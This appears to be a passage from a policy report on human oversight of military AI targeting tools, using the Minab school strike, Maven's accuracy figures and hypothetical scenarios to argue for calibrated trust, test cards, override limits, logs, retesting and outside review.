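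The first of these failures was a human error that dated back years. American intelligence had classified the site as a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which it had once been. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. NDTV, citing a New York Times report, adds that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, unless the officials had a poorer or older picture than the report suggests.

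Officers should have caught the error later. They are expected to check old target data against newer imagery, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. But the administration had demanded an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because planners had prepared targets beforehand, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut staff work on target lists from hours to several minutes.

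Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company added functions after the strike to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that Maven did not do so reliably before, and that staff were counting on a check that did not exist.

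If the officials are right, these staff trusted the software too much, and their mistake was closest to an error of omission. Because the software raised no warning, the record seemed current, but the software may only have repeated it.

The people who reviewed the target afterwards may have had no better chance of catching the error. A proposed target normally passes through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, but these checks are not independent when later reviewers rely on an earlier identification. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard will assess the strike on that basis, and a launch crew at sea could hardly know that the coordinates belonged to a school.

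No one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose job included looking for civilians, reviewed the Minab target. This was partly because the Pentagon had cut the teams by roughly 90 percent, with Central Command's going from ten people to one, and partly because planners chose not to involve them. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times reports that it is unclear whether one would have raised questions about the site. UN investigators nonetheless concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

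It is also unclear what any language model contributed. The New York Times (2026) reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. This qualifies the claim that US forces used the chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets on the first day. Investigators examined whether any AI model or data program was to blame for Minab, but the article does not report an answer.

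### People also misidentify targets without AI

People made the original error at Minab, and a slower staff working on paper might have copied the same wrong entry onto its list. In August 2021, people also misidentified a target in Kabul, which led to an American drone strike that killed ten civilians.

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, describes a case in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

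Ramos had authority, a working radio, well-trained men and several sources of information, more than most supervisors in the other cases had. His sources agreed with one another but were wrong, perhaps because men who have just heard that the enemy is close are more likely to see an enemy. Twenty hours of fighting probably contributed to the error.

He thinks that AI that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting machines make the decision in close combat, where a figure at a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. One case cannot show how often people make such mistakes, but it is a good reason to compare AI with real soldiers rather than ideal ones.

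In a Pentagon comparison, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, according to figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved a good deal since then, and recognising an object in an image is a different task from knowing that a former barracks is now a school.

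Even on those figures, a weak machine could help a stronger analyst. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same object only 6 percent of the time (0.40 × 0.16). But exactly one would be wrong in 43 percent of cases, and finding out which would take time and another source of information. A force that uses AI mainly to go faster gives up much of this benefit.

### When soldiers find out how the checks work

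Admiral Cooper has promised that humans will always make the final decision. Humans did so in the Patriot and *Vincennes* cases, and may have done so in the Minab strike. Soldiers may take this to mean that a person will look at fresh evidence and can say no, but Cooper promised only human approval. According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that such approval may not be enough to ensure control.

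Researchers have not measured how discovering such a gap affects soldiers' trust. If the officers who preferred shared control in Lushenko's experiment pictured a careful reviewer, they would presumably lose some trust on learning that the reviewer had 54 seconds and the same database as the machine.

Soldiers who lose trust in an AI system may also lose trust in the institution that vouched for it. If they conclude that one assurance was empty, they have less reason to believe the next, even if it is true. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait in March 2026, officers who served there said that the Pentagon had ignored concerns about weak defences. AI had no reported role in the incident. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was among the wounded, distrusted the institution rather than its equipment. He called for an outside investigation because the military "investigating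 itself just isn't really working", according to The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*.

Secrecy makes it harder for soldiers to know what to distrust. Investigators gave Central Command their findings on Minab in April, according to KEYT, an American television station. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) by Crust News, a small outlet relaying Bloomberg. An analyst who uses Maven every day but has only press reports to go on cannot tell whether to doubt the software, the database or the colleagues who approved the target. The analyst may doubt all of them or carry on as before.

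## Designing oversight that earns trust

Good oversight makes soldiers trust a system more when it is reliable and less when it is not. Drawing on automation research, *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* defines calibrated trust as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. If a soldier trusts a reliable targeting program only because a general praised it, that trust is not calibrated, because the same praise would have made the soldier trust an unreliable one.

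### One certificate for two systems

Suppose one target-recognition system is wrong in 5 percent of cases and another in 20 percent. Each makes 1,000 recommendations. Soldiers check 800 from each and catch every mistake among those. Then the defence ministry certifies both systems, which reassures the soldiers equally about each, and they check only 400 from each.

| | Mistakes missed before the certificate | Mistakes missed after it |
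|---|---|---|
| System wrong in 5% of cases | 10 | 30 |
| System wrong in 20% of cases | 40 | 120 |

With the certificate, the soldiers make 400 fewer checks on each system, but they miss 20 more mistakes by the better system and 80 more by the worse one. If they had known the error rates, they could have split the 800 checks they still make into 100 for the better system and 700 for the worse, and missed 105 mistakes in total instead of 150.

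Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on what the system is used for. A system that is wrong one time in five may be good enough to aim a drone's camera, while one that is wrong one time in twenty may be too dangerous to choose targets for a strike.

A force can test whether a certificate, or any other form of oversight, calibrates trust. It would give some soldiers a reliable system and others an unreliable one, and measure how often each group follows the advice. If *R* is the share of recommendations that soldiers follow, the quantity to watch is

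$$\text{gap} = R_{\text{reliable}} - R_{\text{unreliable}}$$

Oversight that calibrates trust widens this gap, but a certificate that raises both shares equally leaves it unchanged. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* describes a laboratory study that used part of this design, with an automated aid that was correct about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. The West Point experiment could not measure the gap because its advisers were all equally accurate.

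### Test results that soldiers can use

Soldiers could receive a card that lists how often a system was wrong in testing, in what conditions and in what way. The card should also list untested conditions. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, is one attempt to describe a system's trustworthiness in a form its users can understand.

The West Point cadets responded to a single sentence about testing, but soldiers might not respond correctly to an error rate. General warnings may also achieve little. In 15 sessions with *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for studying trust in AI, users trusted the system too much at 26 steps, and a fixed warning left their trust unchanged at 21 of them. The testbed also measured the AI against a benchmark of general capability rather than of the task at hand, so in every session it classed users as trusting the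 AI too little before they had interacted with it. A force could make the same mistake by giving soldiers a program's overall score when they need to know how it performs in specific conditions, such as fog.

Even a good card will have gaps. Slides on the Pentagon's testing guidebook, published by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, acknowledge that "comprehensive testing is no longer feasible" for many AI components. Tiny changes in a system's input can alter its output. CNAS (2024) therefore recommends continual testing under real-world conditions, with test plans that specify when simulation will replace a field trial and how testers will validate the simulation. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that developers should test early for calibrated trust, so that they do not discover after building a system that its users misjudge it.

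### Written limits and a working override

A written limit specifies who may authorise which level of autonomy, where and for how long. A captain might be allowed to let a drone search one valley by itself for thirty minutes, while only the colonel could let it attack without further approval. Soldiers learn the limits from their orders, and the software can enforce some of them by blocking settings outside the permitted area. Lushenko's officers preferred shared control, which suggests that they might welcome such limits.

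Limits fail when they do not suit the machine they govern. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, the test pilot Greg Search (2026) gives the example of an aircraft that must patrol a rectangular area, one corner of which becomes unavailable. A human pilot would avoid that corner, but an AI agent (software that chooses its own steps towards a goal) may find the new shape much harder to handle. A change that looks trivial in the written order could therefore take the agent outside the conditions it was tested in.

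An override lets a person stop the system only if they have time to notice a problem and act. In one flight test, an agent had to keep an uncrewed aircraft at a set speed and altitude within an area on a map. When the agent made an inappropriate turn, Search, who was overseeing it, ordered it onto a preplanned heading, which reduced the risk of a collision. He had an expert on call and little else to do. He warns that combat will not offer those conditions, and that a fighter pilot chasing an enemy may be able to give an accompanying drone only one command every five minutes.

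Suppose a mistake begins at a random moment in those five minutes and becomes irreversible after 30 seconds. The chance that the pilot can intervene in time is

$$\frac{30}{300} = 10\%$$

The pilot can override the aircraft's agent at any time, yet the override stops only one in ten of the agent's mistakes. A designer could make the agent wait for permission before any irreversible step, but the enemy would often act during the wait. A force that will not accept this delay should tell the pilot how rarely the override will help.

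### Training that includes failures

Soldiers can also learn a system's weaknesses by watching it fail in training. The training examples should include the kinds of mistakes soldiers will see in the field, at roughly the same rate. If a system that is wrong 5 percent of the time is wrong in half the training clips, soldiers will learn to reject good advice.

Mezzacappa and colleagues took a step toward this with the US Army. At one event, ten soldiers with long experience of autonomous systems handled four drone systems, watched live drops and heard explanations of the failures. The researchers' virtual battlefield also included errors that people and machines had made in a wargame and in field exercises, but the researchers have not yet reported the effect on trust.

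General courses are easier to provide. A US Air Force "AI Action Team" of about 100 people is preparing to teach all airmen basic AI literacy, according to Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026). About 500 sailors had taken a Navy orientation class by May 2026. Such courses may correct the belief that AI is always right or always useless, but they cannot teach an operator that a particular program mistakes tractors for tanks.

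### Logs and after-action review

Soldiers cannot adjust their trust to a system's track record unless they know what it is. If nobody visits the farmhouse after the strike, the officer who forwarded the recommendation may never learn whether the program was right. A useful log includes the software version, the data the system received, its recommendation, what the operator looked at and what the operator decided. In an after-action review, the unit compares the log with what it later found on the ground.

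In *Trust but Verify* (Air University Press, 2026), Air Force officer Michael Perry compares such a log to a fighter jet's flight recorder. He thinks commanders in fast operations will have no time for a model's explanations and will have to rely on earlier vetting. He therefore wants developers to build in transparency for training and review, when there is time to use it. His argument is plausible but untested, and soldiers may see the log mainly as evidence for a prosecutor. An operator who fears being prosecuted may check more carefully, or may stop admitting doubts where the system can record them.

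### Fault reports and retesting

An operator who notices strange behaviour needs a quick way to report it, and an answer. Every other unit with the same software also needs a warning, which is easier to give if the force knows where it uses AI. Air Force Materiel Command plans to enter each of its own AI uses in a central registry and to record lessons learned, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. Perry suggests counting user reports and measuring how long each takes to resolve. But a fall in reports could mean either that the system has improved or that soldiers have given up reporting.

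A software update can make old test results worthless. Search observes that an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data would still make errors if the latest update had a bug. But full retesting is expensive. If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below *p*, testers need enough error-free tests to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

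$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad n \ge \frac{3}{p}$$

Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests with no errors. If two people spend three minutes each on every test, the work takes 300 person-hours, or seven and a half working weeks for one person. A force whose supplier updates the software every month would need a sizeable team to repeat the full test each time. It can rerun a smaller set of difficult cases after each update and save the full test for major changes, but it will then know less about rare errors.

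### Review from outside the unit

An outside reviewer has fewer reasons to keep a tool in use than a unit that has planned its operations around it, provided the reviewer's career does not depend on the unit's commander. The reviewer also needs independent data and the power to suspend the tool. Soldiers need to see the findings, or at least a summary of what they should do differently.

Lushenko's result on regulation is the closest evidence that outside review would increase trust, but it doesn't show that the trust would be deserved. Review fails when reviewers only read the unit's own paperwork, or when their findings stay secret, as the Pentagon's findings on the Minab strike have.

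### A battalion receives a target-recognition tool

A hypothetical battalion is about to receive a tool that marks enemy vehicles in drone video. Testers try it on 500 daytime scenes from similar terrain, 400 of open ground and 100 of villages. The tool is wrong in 20 scenes of each kind, so its overall error rate is 8 percent. But it is wrong in 5 percent of the open-ground scenes and 20 percent of the village scenes, so the overall rate is not accurate for either setting.

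The operators' card lists both rates, with warnings that the village figure comes from only 100 scenes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 28 percent, and that nobody has tested the tool at night. The battalion commander then writes the limits. On open ground by day, a company commander may request a strike on a marked vehicle if another sensor confirms it. In villages, operators may use the tool only to decide where to point a camera. Nobody may use it at night. All permissions lapse after thirty days or when the software changes, whichever comes first.

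In training, each operator watches 20 clips of open ground, one with a mistake, and 20 of villages, four with mistakes. Operators repeat the course if they accept every mark in the villages or reject every mark on open ground. For the first two weeks in the field, the tool runs but nobody acts on its marks. Patrols find that 11 of its 200 marks on open ground, or 5.5 percent, were wrong. This is close to the test result, so the operators now have some evidence of their own.

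In the fourth week, the supplier changes the software to cope better with dust. The permissions should lapse, but the supplier tells only the brigade, and the brigade does not tell the battalion. A corporal reports that the tool has begun to mark farm trailers as rocket launchers. Nobody answers the report for four days. On the fifth day, the tool marks a launcher on open ground, a thermal camera shows a long, warm vehicle, and the company commander requests a strike, which kills two farmers.

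The battalion commander suspends the tool at once. The log shows that the operator followed the limits as the battalion understood them, and that the thermal image confirmed only that something long and warm was there. An outside team then runs both versions of the software on the same 100 scenes of open ground. The old version gets 5 wrong and the new one gets 12 wrong. If the new version's true error rate were still 5 percent, it would get 12 or more wrong in only about four of every thousand such tests, so the update is probably to blame.

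Whether to continue depends on what the battalion would do without the tool. The outside team gives the same 100 scenes to soldiers without it, and they get 9 wrong. The new version is therefore worse than no tool, while the old one seems better, though a difference of four mistakes could easily be chance. The tool could also lower the error rate and still lead to more deaths. If soldiers working alone find 100 targets and are wrong about 9 percent, they make 9 mistakes, but if the tool helps them find 300 and they are wrong about 5 percent, they make 15.

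The commander could reasonably return to the old version for pointing cameras, and allow strikes again only after more tests and with a human observer as the second source. The battalion would also need a rule that the tool stops working after an update until someone renews its permissions. The operators should see the results for both versions, which would give them good reason to distrust the new software more than the old. They would also have reason to distrust the reporting system until the next corporal's report got a faster answer.

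### The Air Force debate on AI agents

The US Air Force plans to fly uncrewed "collaborative combat aircraft" alongside crewed fighters, with agents that could eventually control everything except target selection and the use of weapons. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey wants "high trust human machine teams", as he said on a panel transcribed in AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*. But comfort and high trust are desirable only if the agents are good, and a well-designed programme would leave airmen uncomfortable with a bad one.

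Doctrine is difficult to write because an agent can surprise its operator and still be right. Pilots normally treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. Search argues that this habit would waste the agents' ability to find solutions that nobody programmed, which is part of their value. The Air Force has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for the new aircraft, but he finds no guidance on how to judge whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken".

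Some invented numbers show how hard the judgement is. Suppose an agent malfunctions on 2 percent of tasks, always in a way that surprises the operator, and also surprises the operator on 10 percent of the tasks it performs correctly. The chance that a given surprise is a malfunction is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.10} \approx 17\%$$

An operator who overrides the AI every time it does something surprising will reject about five good decisions for each fault caught. That may be worthwhile if the fault could cause a mid-air collision, but it probably isn't on a quiet patrol.

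Search proposes an "agent manual" for all aircraft that share the same control software. It would rate a task's risk by how hard the task is for the agent and how much attention the operator has available. Simulators would show how reliable the agent is on different tasks. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall also considers simulations and exercises the key to building operators' trust in these aircraft. The value of such simulations and exercises depends on how closely they resemble combat, and Search warns that sensor data may be better in training than on live missions.

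On permissions, Nichols argues in War on the Rocks that the Pentagon should place AI agents under commanders and qualify the agents on real missions, with humans accountable for the risk. Soldiers and pilots already qualify this way. But an agent's software may be updated after it qualifies, so its qualification would have to apply to a particular version and set of tasks.

### Perry's scheme for judging language models

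Perry wants commanders to judge a language model somewhat as they judge a junior lieutenant, by its character, competence and control. Character covers ethics, fairness and safety; competence covers truthfulness, robustness and privacy; and control covers transparency and accountability. He weights each measure by its importance in military decisions. Factual accuracy under misleading prompts and the accuracy of the model's internal knowledge have the highest weight, 1.5. Privacy has the lowest, 0.8, because he expects secure military networks to reduce the privacy risk.

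The weights rank priorities sensibly, but adding them into a total score would distort that ranking. The twelve measures of character have a combined weight of 13.9, the eight measures of competence 10.4, and the two measures of control 2.6. Character would thus make up just over half of the total and control less than a tenth, because Perry lists more measures of character. A good score on stereotypes could also offset a poor score on invented facts. Perry writes that a model which cannot stay factually accurate "should be grounded", which calls for a minimum standard of accuracy rather than a weight.

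In the end he did not apply the weights numerically, because the scores use different scales. He compared rankings instead, and judged models from OpenAI and Meta the most promising. The data came from a 2024 benchmark study of models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer models have since replaced. He could not assess control, because the two measures he proposes for it do not yet exist as working tests. One would measure how well a model explains itself, and the other whether investigators can trace its advice back to its inputs. Until these tests exist, he recommends that people judge both qualities in simulated scenarios and interviews.

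A commander could still use the scheme as a list of questions to ask before accepting a model. It cannot yet provide a score that would justify soldiers trusting one model more than another, and it leaves out most of what oversight involves.

### Who should define trustworthiness

Perry, a serving officer, chose his own weights. A lawyer might have given more weight to accountability, and a sergeant might have added a measure of whether the model works when the network fails. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, argues that the people who use a system in combat should have the final say.

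His best argument is that officials can approve equipment that fails the people who depend on it. He recalls radios that passed every laboratory test but overheated in the field. He would ask whether an AI system works with poor communications, reduces the operator's mental load, fits into a command post without an engineer's help, and fails gracefully. He wants Congress to require an assessment of operators' trust before a system goes into production. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would settle conflicts between technical, legal and operational demands, and could hold back a system that operators had not shown confidence in.

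Plummer's questions are good, but he also expects operators to judge trustworthiness by adoption, which is a poor measure. The Patriot crews used their system despite its flaws. Operators also learn mostly from frequent, visible faults. If a tool makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 uses, a unit that uses it 200 times has an 82 percent chance of seeing none (0.999²⁰⁰). Civilians whom such a mistake could kill have the most at stake, but they have no part in the assessment.

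Lawyers and officials can take account of those people. They can also combine records from many units, which is the only practical way to detect rare errors. They can refuse an unlawful use even if every soldier in the battalion likes the tool. But they may end up checking documents because documents are easier to check than behaviour in a command post. Plummer warns that Pentagon programmes drift towards whatever officials can most easily measure and defend.

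Both approaches take time and people. If 30 soldiers try a tool for ten working days, the battalion loses 300 person-days of other work, and it may have to repeat part of the trial after a major update. Official review needs testers and lawyers who understand the software, and it delays the tool's arrival. For software that schedules trucks, operators' experience and a brief security check may be enough. For software that helps choose targets, it seems reasonable to give operators and officials each a veto that the other cannot overrule. Operators would decide whether they can use the system under pressure, and officials would decide whether it meets the law and a stated limit on errors.

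This arrangement would be slower than Plummer's, in which a single official resolves the conflicts. But Plummer wants that official to report directly to the secretary of defense, who may be pressing for faster deployment. The official would need some protection from the secretary to be able to tell a battalion to wait.
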